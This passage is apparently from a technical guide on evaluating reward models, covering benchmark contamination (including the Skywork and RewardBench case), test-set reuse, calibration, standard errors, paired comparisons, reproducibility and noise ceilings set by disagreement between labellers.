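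Thresholds don't transfer well between projects. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses runs of five tokens with a 30% overlap. It also uses an embedding threshold of 0.85, where Ong and colleagues used 0.95, but the two numbers aren't comparable because they come from different embedding models. Token-based thresholds also depend on the language. *Jais 3* found that a common English-centred tokeniser splits an Arabic word into about four tokens, so an 8-gram covers less than two words and would match almost anything. A sensible way to choose a threshold is to sort the candidate pairs by similarity, read a sample from each band, and set the cut-off at the point below which most pairs are different requests.

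For reward models, evaluators should search the responses for leaks separately from the prompts. *Tulu 3* compares only prompts, because developers often regenerate the responses in a training set. This works for finding reused prompts, but it can't show whether the reward model was also trained on the two responses it is tested on, which is the more damaging leak.

### What to do with the matches

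An evaluator who controls training should remove matches from the training set, which keeps the test set whole. If the reward model already exists, the only option is to remove test comparisons, as Ong and colleagues did, which changes the test. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a report on a speech model, found that removing exact matches lowered the scores of most of the systems it compared, probably because the matches were common factual questions, which are easy and which people ask independently in many places.

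A fall in score after removing test items that match the training data is weak evidence of memorisation, because those items may have been easy. A better test also scores a second reward model that never saw the suspect data. If both models lose three points when the matches are removed, the matches were easy. If the suspect model loses five points and the other loses one, the four-point difference probably comes from the leak. Flagged overlap may also have no visible effect. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on the uncontaminated parts, and found them similar for most tasks, with no clear link to the amount of contamination.

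These searches don't work on pretraining text that the evaluator can't see, but the evaluator can probe the language model itself. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a test problem and checks whether the model can reproduce the rest word for word. A model that can do this was almost certainly trained on the problem, but failure doesn't rule out a leak.

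Another safeguard is to choose benchmarks by release date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, avoided benchmarks released more than a month before their base language model. A benchmark chosen this way is unlikely to have been in the pretraining data, but it may reuse older prompts that were, or overlap with preference data that the developer added later.

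### The Skywork case

In 2024, Liu and colleagues released Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a dataset of about 82,000 preference pairs, along with two reward models trained on it. The larger model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. The RewardBench team then told them that about 5,000 prompts in the dataset might overlap with the benchmark. Nearly all of these came from Magpie Ultra, a subset that Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had generated by the method described above. The RewardBench team suspected that the prompts had been in Llama's training data, but nobody established the cause.

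Liu and colleagues searched their dataset for overlap with RewardBench, using a script from the RewardBench team that detects shared runs of more than seven words or tokens. They found that 5,402 of their prompts matched 673 RewardBench prompts, out of fewer than 3,000 in its four main sections. In Preference 700K, 15,349 prompts matched 800 RewardBench prompts, and in Nectar, another popular dataset, 2,394 matched 381.

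Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra only. This cut the matching training prompts by 92%, from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%, from 673 to 460. One benchmark prompt may match many training prompts, and removing most of them still leaves it with a match, so an evaluator should report both counts.

They then retrained both reward models on the remaining 77,000 pairs. If the leak had inflated the original scores, the new ones should have been lower. Instead, both averages rose:

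| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original data | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, cleaned data | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 27B, original data | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues read the removed prompts and saw nothing unusual about them. They suggest that the preferences in the removed pairs may have conflicted with RewardBench's. This is plausible because the pairs shared only prompts with RewardBench. Llama generated Magpie Ultra's responses, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the winners. If ArmoRM's preferences differed from RewardBench's, training on those pairs would have taught the model the wrong preferences for the test prompts.

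There are more mundane explanations too. Liu and colleagues kept the training settings the same, but they mention using a small validation set to decide when to stop the retraining and don't mention one for the original models, which trained for two full passes. Stopping at a better point could account for half a point in the score. Chance could too, since sampling error alone typically moves the four-section average by about that much with sections of this size. Testing both versions on the same comparisons cancels some of that error, but retraining adds its own randomness.

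Later results suggest that the earlier difference was due to chance, at least for the larger model. *RewardBench 2* reports scores of 75.8 for the 27B model trained on the original data and 75.3 for the one trained on cleaned data, which reverses the earlier order. The leak probably had little effect on the score in either direction.

Leaked answers, however, can inflate scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole reasoning benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. The Skywork result is therefore no reason to skip decontamination, but it does show that the number of matching prompts poorly predicts the error in a score.

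### New prompts and harder tasks in RewardBench 2

The surest way to avoid a leak is to use prompts that nobody has published. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* are unreleased messages that people sent to chatbots through WildChat, a project that collects conversations with users' consent. The team sorted the prompts with quality and topic classifiers and inspected them by hand, reducing about 3,000 candidates to 1,865. They also checked for overlap with twenty widely used language model evaluations, using the *Tulu 3* tools, and found none.

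That check covered other tests but not the datasets people use to train reward models. The 450 safety prompts also came from CoCoNot, an existing public dataset, so a reward model could already have been trained on them. Now that the benchmark is public, its prompts can leak into training data too.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark than on the first RewardBench. The two benchmarks differ in much more than their prompts, so the drop does not show how much contamination had inflated the old scores.

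One change was the format. In the first RewardBench, a reward model has to score one good response above one bad one, while in most of *RewardBench 2* it has to score the good response above three bad ones, which lowers the score from guessing from 50% to 25%. Suppose a reward model scores the good response above any given bad one 93% of the time. If the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, it will score the good response above all three about 84% of the time. This is higher than $0.93^3 \approx 80\%$ because the three comparisons share the same good response and so are not independent. The new format could therefore lower the score by nine points even if the prompts, the subject and the quality of the model stayed the same.

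The subjects changed as well. *RewardBench 2* added tests of factual accuracy, of precise instructions (such as ending every sentence with an emoji) and of questions with several right answers. Three of its six sections do have rough counterparts in the first version. The original 27B Skywork model scored as follows:

| Subject | First RewardBench | *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Well-written answers that miss the question | 91.4 (Chat Hard) | 93.2 (Focus) |
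| Safety | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| Mathematics (with code in the first version) | 96.1 (Reasoning) | 70.5 (Math) |
| Overall average | 93.8 | 75.8 |

The model scored slightly higher on Focus than on Chat Hard, even though all the Focus prompts are new and the format is harder. The overall 20-point drop comes from mathematics and the added subjects, especially precise instructions, where the model scored 40.3. This suggests that most of the drop reflects harder tasks rather than unfamiliar prompts.

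However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of new prompts. Focus may have easier wrong answers than Chat Hard, and Skywork's training data seems to suit this kind of test. Among the reward models that *RewardBench 2* trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the one trained on Skywork data scored 92.3 on Focus, while the one trained on *Tulu 3* data scored 76.2. Isolating the effect would require repeating the first RewardBench's recipe with the same subjects and two-response format, changing only the prompts. The difference in scores would then estimate how much the old prompts had inflated each model's score. *RewardBench 2* also reports that its scores correlate with some downstream uses of reward models, which is evidence that the benchmark is useful but does not explain why scores fell.

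### Using up a test set by choosing on it

A test set can lose its value even if none of its prompts enter the training data. *BAITBENCH* describes repeatedly querying one held-out set as a form of leakage, in which information reaches the model through the evaluator rather than the data.

The earlier example of twenty reward models, all with a true accuracy of 70%, shows where the winner's lucky margin comes from. On 500 comparisons, the typical error in one score is

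$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 2.05 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The largest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the twenty models therefore scores about $70 + 1.87 \times 2.05 \approx 73.8\%$, but would score about 70% on 500 fresh comparisons. Trying more models inflates the top score further, but slowly. The best of five would score about 72.4% and the best of 100 about 75.1%. Enlarging the test set has a bigger effect. With 5,000 comparisons, the best of twenty would score only about 71.2%.

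Real variants tend to fail on the same comparisons, which reduces the winner's advantage. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the spread between their scores halves, and so does the advantage, to about 1.9 points. Checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different moments in training, often have correlated errors like this. But a developer may save hundreds of checkpoints, and 1.9 points is still more than many published improvements.

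Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their scores on RewardBench. The standard Bradley–Terry loss came first with 93.8, but four others scored between 93.3 and 93.7, too close to establish a winner. The 93.8 is also the headline score of their 27B model, so they used the same benchmark to choose the method and to report the result. They later filtered the data further and reached 96.8, but did not release that model, and wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or better rewards.

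Developers copy methods that score well on a public leaderboard, so the community as a whole tunes to the test even if each team submits only once. *RewardBench 2* found possible evidence of this. Among reward models that its own team had trained, scores on the first and second versions of the benchmark were closely correlated. The correlation was weaker among other people's models, which the team reads as a sign that some had adapted to the first version. However, the outside models also differed more in design and training data, which could weaken the correlation without any tuning to the test.

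The simplest remedy is to withhold the test set until the end, ideally with somebody outside the team holding the labels and computing the final score once. If the team needs more than one score, it can agree on the number of queries in advance and log them, so that readers can judge how much selection affected the result. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists hidden labels, encryption and canary strings among the standard defences for public benchmarks. Canary strings are unusual pieces of text that help developers find the benchmark in training data and filter it out. Encryption and canary strings protect against leaked text but don't prevent selection through repeated queries.

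Statisticians have also designed hold-outs that stay reliable over many queries. In the approach that Dwork and colleagues developed in the 2010s, the developer can query the test set only through a program that compares each model's training accuracy with its held-out accuracy. If the two are close, the program returns the training accuracy, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and each such answer uses up part of a fixed budget. This scheme suits reward models badly because they memorise their training data, so the difference would exceed the threshold on nearly every query. Using the validation set in place of the training set should avoid this, as long as the developer has not already overfitted to the validation set.

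Once a test set has reached its limit on uses, the team needs fresh data. A team that can afford 2,000 new comparisons might split them into four sealed sets of 500 and open one for each major release. Each score then has a typical error of about two percentage points, compared with about one for all 2,000 together, but even the fourth release is tested on data that did not influence its development.

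## Computing held-out accuracy and its margin of error

Computing accuracy on a sealed test set takes a few lines of code, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether 72% is a real improvement on 70%, or how confident the reward model was when it was wrong.

### Log loss and calibration

Suppose a reward model gets two test pairs wrong. In the first, it scores the rejected response 4.6 higher, which means 99% confidence under the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, the gap is only 0.4, or 60% confidence. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but log loss penalises the more confident one more heavily. Log loss is the training loss averaged over the test comparisons. Each comparison contributes $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the human's choice. The first mistake therefore has a loss of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.61$ and the second $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$.

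A model that assigns 50% probability to each response in every pair has a log loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per comparison, and a model with good accuracy can have a higher loss. A model that is right 70% of the time but 99% confident on every pair has a log loss of $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 4.61 \approx 1.39$. With the same accuracy but 70% confidence on every pair, its log loss would be 0.61.

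A high log loss can come from ranking pairs wrongly or from misplaced confidence. Expected calibration error measures only the second. The evaluator sorts comparisons into bins by the model's confidence in whichever response it favours, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of pairs the model ranked correctly:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

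where $n_b$ is the number of comparisons in bin $b$. Here is an invented example with 2,000 comparisons and an overall accuracy of 70%:

| Comparisons | Average confidence | Ranked correctly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 600 | 78% | 75% | 3 points |
| 400 | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |

The calibration error is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 7.5 = 2.4$ points. A perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 1.2 points by chance on bins of this size, so the total is not alarming. But the overconfidence in the last bin is too large to be chance. Dividing all scores by a constant chosen on the validation set would reduce this overconfidence without changing any rankings.

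Many datasets store the preferred response in a fixed position, which can spoil this calculation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always put the preferred item second, so its calibration diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities. If an evaluator bins the probability given to the preferred response, the outcome is correct 100% of the time in every bin, which makes the result meaningless. Binning by the model's confidence in the response it favours, as above, avoids this problem.

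Accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated, but not always. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) took models from the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard and converted their scores for four responses into probabilities that each response was the best. Better calibration correlated strongly with a higher overall score, but the correlation was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well on these tasks because one small slip makes an answer wrong. They leave open how much poor calibration harms a policy trained on the scores.

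### Pairs that people call ties

When labellers can say that two responses are equally good, the evaluator can drop those pairs or give every reward model half a point for each. Suppose 300 of 2,000 pairs are ties and a model gets 70% of the other 1,700 right. Dropping the ties gives an accuracy of 70%, while half credit gives $(1{,}190 + 150)/2{,}000 = 67\%$. The choice may matter less in training. *RENEW* (2026) compared leaving ties out with labelling them 0.5 for models of simple puzzle games, and found small, inconsistent effects.

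Dropping ties discards a useful test, since a good reward model should give tied responses similar scores. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, notes that Bradley–Terry models often give them sizeable gaps instead. An extension of the model predicts ties directly. With a score gap $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$ and a constant $k > 1$,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \ln k), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \ln k),$$

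and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With $k = 2$ and equal scores, each outcome has a probability of one third. With a gap of 1.2, A wins with probability 0.62, B with 0.13, and they tie with 0.25. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied this model to preference learning but had no human-labelled data with ties to test it on.

In its section on questions with several right answers, *RewardBench 2* gives a model credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the spread among the right ones. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and the model scores "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.0, it passes the first test but fails the second.

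### Averages over easy and hard pairs

Test sets often contain several categories, and the overall score depends on how they are weighted. *RewardBench 2* averages its six categories equally, although the largest has 495 prompts and the smallest 102. On this average, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scores 79.5, and the dedicated reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 76.7. Weighting the categories by number of prompts gives about 80.4 and 83.0, which reverses the order. Gemini does much better than QRM on mathematics and precise instructions, which together have 18% of the prompts but a third of the weight in the equal average.

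The evaluator should choose weights that reflect what the reward model will be used for, and fix them before seeing any scores, because neither average is correct in general. *RewardBench* (2024), the first version of the benchmark, gave one section half weight, partly because that section's data were noisy. That is a reasonable judgement, but readers need the category scores to apply their own weights.

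The mix of clear and close choices matters just as much. An early example is Meta's evaluation of the reward models for Llama 2, a chat model it released in 2023. Meta's labellers chose the better of two responses and then graded how much better it was. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of labels and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each had the following accuracy on its own kind of test data:

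| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

The overall accuracy of 63.2% averages good performance on clear choices with performance close to chance on pairs that labellers could barely separate. People agree less about close pairs, which limits how well any model can do on them. If 40% of the test pairs had been "significantly better", 30% "better", 20% "slightly better" and 10% "negligibly better", the same helpfulness model would have scored about 70%.

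Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the assistant. That seems right early in training, but a policy that already writes good responses may produce mostly pairs close in quality, and then accuracy on those pairs matters more.

### The standard error

A different sample of test comparisons would have given a slightly different accuracy. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ independent comparisons, it is

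$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

A reward model that scores 70% on 2,000 held-out comparisons has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 2{,}000} \approx 0.010$, or 1.0 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 68% to 72%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies this interval by treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The interval therefore accounts only for chance variation in which questions were drawn.

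The formula fails on small sets. A model that gets 20 out of 20 comparisons right has a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and found that with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can compute. For the perfect score above, it runs from 84% to 100%. This problem matters most for individual categories, such as the 160 precise-instruction prompts, where Gemini's 61.9% has a standard error of 3.8 points.

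### Comparisons that share a prompt or a labeller

The standard error above assumes independent comparisons. If six of them come from one ranking of four responses, a reward model that misunderstands the prompt will probably get several wrong together, so the six provide less information than six comparisons on different prompts. With $m$ comparisons per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between the model's results on any two of them, the variance grows by the design effect:

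$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5.$$

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor, which raises it from 1.0 to about 1.6 points. The 2,000 comparisons give the same precision as only 800 independent ones. If $\rho$ were 1, they would give the same precision as 333, or one per prompt.

Groups in real data vary in size, and nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Miller's clustered standard error handles both problems. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model ranks comparison $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $\bar s$ be the overall accuracy. Then

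$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. If errors within a group tend to go the same way, the inner sums are large and so is the standard error. Miller tried it on reading tests with several questions per passage. On one, called DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, while on another, RACE-H, it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.51. It is safer to compute the adjustment than to guess.

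Comparisons judged by the same labeller also form a group, often a large one. If 40 labellers each judged 50 comparisons, a correlation of only 0.02 within each labeller's comparisons gives a design effect of $1 + 49 \times 0.02 \approx 2$. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model predicts these 40 people can group by prompt alone, but a claim about other labellers like them requires grouping by labeller. If only one person judged each prompt, grouping by labeller also accounts for correlation within prompts. If several people judged the same prompts, the evaluator can add the variances from grouping by labeller and by prompt, then subtract the variance from grouping by each combination of labeller and prompt.

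The bootstrap can also estimate the standard error, by simulation. The evaluator draws 333 prompts at random from the original 333, with repeats allowed, takes every comparison that belongs to each, and computes the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of these accuracies is the estimate. Drawing whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question, is essential because drawing single comparisons would treat them as independent again.

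Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient for weighted category averages and calibration error, whose formulas are awkward. However, in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both bootstrap intervals and intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow on small sets. Forty labellers may therefore be too few for a reliable interval, however many comparisons each one supplied.

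### Comparing two reward models

Suppose reward models A and B score the same 2,000 comparisons. Both are right on 1,240 and both are wrong on 440. Only A is right on 180, and only B is right on 140. Their accuracies are 71% and 69%, a gap of 2 percentage points.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets gives a standard error for the gap of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29 + 0.69 \times 0.31}{2{,}000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points},$$

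and a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 4.8, which includes zero. But the models met the same easy and hard pairs, so most of that luck cancels. Only the 320 pairs on which one was right and the other wrong can separate them. The difference between the models is +1 on 180 pairs, −1 on 140 and 0 on the rest, so the paired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{320/2{,}000 - 0.02^2}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}.$$

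The interval now runs from about 0.2 to 3.8, which favours A. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) instead reports paired results on *RewardBench 2* as the share of 2,000 bootstrap samples in which one method beats the other. For A and B, that share would be about 99%.

This result still assumes independent comparisons. With a design effect of 2.5 for the differences, the paired standard error would rise to 1.4 points and A's lead would no longer be clear. To check whether the lead remains clear, the evaluator can put the differences into the clustered formula in place of the individual results.

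Published results rarely include the number of comparisons that only one model got right, so the paired standard error of a gap usually has to be approximated. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared thousands of pairs of language models and found that this error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. In the example here, the paired error is 0.9 points and the single-score error is 1.0. Wang studied language models answering questions, not reward models, so the rule is only a rough guide. It implies that a one-point gap on 2,000 comparisons is weak evidence that one model is better.

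Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much randomness in training affects the score. Razin and colleagues trained each of their reward models three times and counted accuracies within 1% of each other as a tie. But as Wang points out, runs tested on the same questions cannot show how much the score depends on those questions.

### How many comparisons a one-point gap needs

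Evaluators usually call a gap real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which keeps false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. For a true gap $\delta$ to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So $\delta$ must be 2.80 standard errors. Writing $v$ for the variance of the difference on a single comparison, the standard error is $\sqrt{v/n}$, and

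$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}.$$

When two models have similar accuracy, $v$ is roughly the share of comparisons that only one of them gets right, which was 0.16 for A and B. Detecting a one-point gap then takes $7.85 \times 0.16 / 0.01^2 \approx 12{,}600$ independent comparisons. A design effect of 2.5 raises this to about 31,000. Detecting a three-point gap takes only about 1,400 independent comparisons, consistent with Miller's advice that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions.

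Two variants of one reward model may disagree much less often. If they disagree on only 5% of comparisons, about 3,900 comparisons are enough to detect a one-point gap. With the original 2,000 comparisons, an evaluator could reliably detect a gap between A and B only if it were at least 2.5 points, and would miss a true gap of two points about 39% of the time.

### Different scores from the same model and data

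Besides sampling error, software settings can also change a score. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran one reward model on one dataset with RewardBench's software, changing only the batch size, which is the number of texts the software processes together. The scores were 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% for batch sizes of one, two and three.

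The investigation found several faults, many of them in widely used software for running models rather than in RewardBench itself. To process texts of different lengths together, the software fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. Many reward models' scores are read at the token that marks the end of the text, so errors in padding or truncation can cause the score to be read at the wrong token. For one model, the software truncated long texts without restoring the final token. For another kind of model, five identical copies of a text in one batch received scores from −1.98 to −2.74. The user had also run the model without the required formatting around each message.

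After turning off truncation, moving the padding to the left and restoring the proper formatting, Interconnects got between 45.2% and 46.1% from the user's model at batch sizes from 1 to 20. The remaining variation comes largely from rounding in the model's arithmetic, which changes slightly with the batch. Interconnects' figures don't clearly support its suspicion that models with small average score gaps between preferred and rejected responses would be the most sensitive to batch size. A much stronger model, with an average gap of 2.6, ranged from 76.4% to 77.6%, varying about as much as the user's model, whose average gap was close to zero.

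According to Interconnects, an error of 1–3% is unavoidable in most results of this kind. An evaluator should therefore run all models under the same settings, check that identical texts get identical scores, and repeat at least one run with a different batch size before trusting a one-point gap.

Using a language model as a judge adds another source of error, because the result depends on which model is chosen and how its instructions are worded. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors ignoring these choices were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones in two applications. Adding data made the confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around a value that still depended on one judge and one prompt.

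### What to report beside an accuracy

- The number of comparisons, prompts, labellers and response models in the test set, and which of these also occur in training.
- The standard error or 95% interval, with the grouping used to compute it.
- Log loss and calibration error, with the number of bins.
- The number of human ties and of tied scores, and the credit given for each.
- Accuracy and number of comparisons for each category and strength of preference, with the weights behind any average.
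- For two reward models, the gap, its paired standard error, and the number of comparisons that each alone got right.
- The number of training runs and the spread of their scores.
- The software version, batch size, numerical precision, message format, and treatment of long texts.
- The result on every individual comparison, if privacy allows, so that others can regroup the data or run a paired test against a new model.

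## Reading accuracy against disagreement between people

A reward model that matches 70% of held-out labels may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much people disagree about the labels. If everybody agrees about every pair, a perfect model would score 100%. If only six people in ten prefer the more popular response in each pair, even a perfect model would score about 60%, and 70% on a large test set suggests a leak or a mistake in the calculation. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator also needs the inter-labeller agreement, which is how often two labellers choose the same response in the same pair, and the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach on labels about which people disagree.

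### The ceiling when people want different things

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first response in a pair. Two labellers picked at random both choose the first response with probability $p^2$ and both choose the second with probability $(1-p)^2$, so

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

A standard reward model gives the same answer whoever the labeller is. If it picks the first response, it matches a random labeller with probability $p$, and if it picks the second, with probability $1-p$. The best it can do is pick the more popular one:

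$$\text{ceiling} = \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

In an invented dataset, 90% of people prefer the first response in half of the pairs, and 60% prefer it in the other half.

| Pairs | Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.9$ | 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% | 90% |
| $p = 0.6$ | 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% | 60% |
| All | 67% | 75% |

A reward model can score 72% on this dataset, five points above inter-labeller agreement, without any leak or error. Labellers' own choices are sometimes unusual, so they predict other people's choices less well than a model that gives the popular answer every time. For any $p$, agreement can't exceed the accuracy of always giving the popular answer, because agreement is an average of $p$ and $1-p$, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$ themselves, and an average can't exceed the larger of its parts. A claim that a reward model "agrees with people more than people agree with each other" is therefore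 less impressive than it sounds.

Agreement alone does not determine the ceiling on accuracy. With 67% agreement, the ceiling is 67% if people are unanimous on 34% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but 79% if about 79% of people prefer one response in every pair. For an average agreement $A$, the ceiling lies between $A$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\big)$. Narrowing that range requires several labels per pair.

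### The correction when one answer is right

Some comparisons do have a right answer, for example when one response solves an equation correctly and the other doesn't. Disagreement then means that somebody made a mistake. Suppose each labeller is right with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives the same formula as before with a different meaning. If they agree 73% of the time,

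$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.73 - 1}\big) \approx 0.84.$$

Labellers are right about 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match only 84% of their labels. A model that is right with probability $a$ matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If it matches 70% of labels,

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q) = 0.70 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{0.70 - (1-q)}{2q-1} \approx \frac{0.539}{0.678} \approx 0.795.$$

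The model is therefore right about 80% of the time, not far behind the labellers.

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this correction to a scoring formula for travel plans. Three travel experts compared each pair of itineraries, and two experts agreed 71.7% of the time. Using a three-answer variant of the model, the paper estimated that an expert is right 83.9% of the time. The formula matched 60.3% of the labels, which the paper corrected to 68.9%. But each label was the majority vote of three experts, and 68.9% is exactly the result of correcting with a single expert's reliability. In the two-answer model above, a majority of three experts who agree this often would be right about 92% of the time, and the formula's corrected accuracy would be nearer 62%.

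The correction also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose labellers always get 46% of pairs right (the easy ones) and guess on the other 54% (the hard ones). Two labellers then agree on 73% of pairs, which is all of the easy ones plus half of the hard ones (27%). If a reward model matches 70% of labels, 27 of those percentage points come from matching guesses on hard pairs and the other 43 come from easy pairs. Since the labels on hard pairs are guesses, they can't show whether the model is right on those pairs, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from 43% to 97%.

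Labellers and the reward model can also make the same mistakes. If a confident tone sways both, they will agree on false answers, and the correction will count those judgements as correct. Checking a sample of labels against answers from the researchers or from specialists would catch some of these errors.

The correction misleads most when people hold different values. In the invented dataset above, a model that always picks the popular response scores 75%, the highest score possible. The correction would turn that 75% into 93%, as though the model got one pair in fourteen wrong. It would also count the choices of the 40% of people who prefer the other response as errors, although liking short answers isn't a mistake.

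### Single votes, majority votes and leaving one person out

Many datasets collect several votes on each pair and publish only the winner. A majority is easier to predict than a single vote, because it is less likely to favour the unpopular response. Here are the scores of an ideal reward model, one that always picks the more popular response, on the same invented dataset:

| Test label | Pairs at 0.9 | Pairs at 0.6 | All |
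|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 65% | 81% |
| Majority of five | 99% | 68% | 84% |

The model is the same in every row, so its accuracy is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many votes each label is based on. Comparing the model's accuracy on majority labels with the agreement rate between individual labellers makes the model look better relative to people than it is. Accuracy on single votes is a better measure of how often a user will agree with the reward model, while accuracy on majority votes is a better measure of how often the model agrees with the larger group.

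Another approach uses people as the yardstick. For a leave-one-out score, the evaluator removes one labeller's vote, checks whether it matches the majority of the remaining votes, and averages over labellers and pairs. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, report a figure of this kind for AI-generated graphic design. Panels of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. They split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. For each pair, Zhu and colleagues took the share of the panel on the winning side:

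$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 \approx 0.741.$$

They call 74.1% the ceiling for a single rater. Their best reward model matched 61.1% of the panel's majorities, apparently 13 points short.

However, this formula doesn't actually leave anybody out. In a 3–2 vote it credits three designers with matching a majority that depends on their own votes. Take away one of those three, and the other four are tied. Take away one of the two in the minority, and the others are 3–1 against that person. With half credit for ties, a designer matches the others in 30% of such cases, not 60%, and the leave-one-out score becomes

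$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 \approx 0.60.$$

If five people voted at random, the first formula would give a "ceiling" of 69% and the second would give 50%. The reward model also has to be scored against the same four votes as the designer. This lowers its score to about 58% if its validation pairs split like the rest of the dataset, about two points below a single designer.

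After the correction, the majority vote of four designers predicts a fifth designer's vote 60% of the time. A reward model that had learnt the wider profession's taste could do better, so 60% isn't a ceiling either. Two designers in these panels agreed on 57.6% of pairs, which by the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 70%, so the ceiling for predicting single votes is between 60% and 70%.

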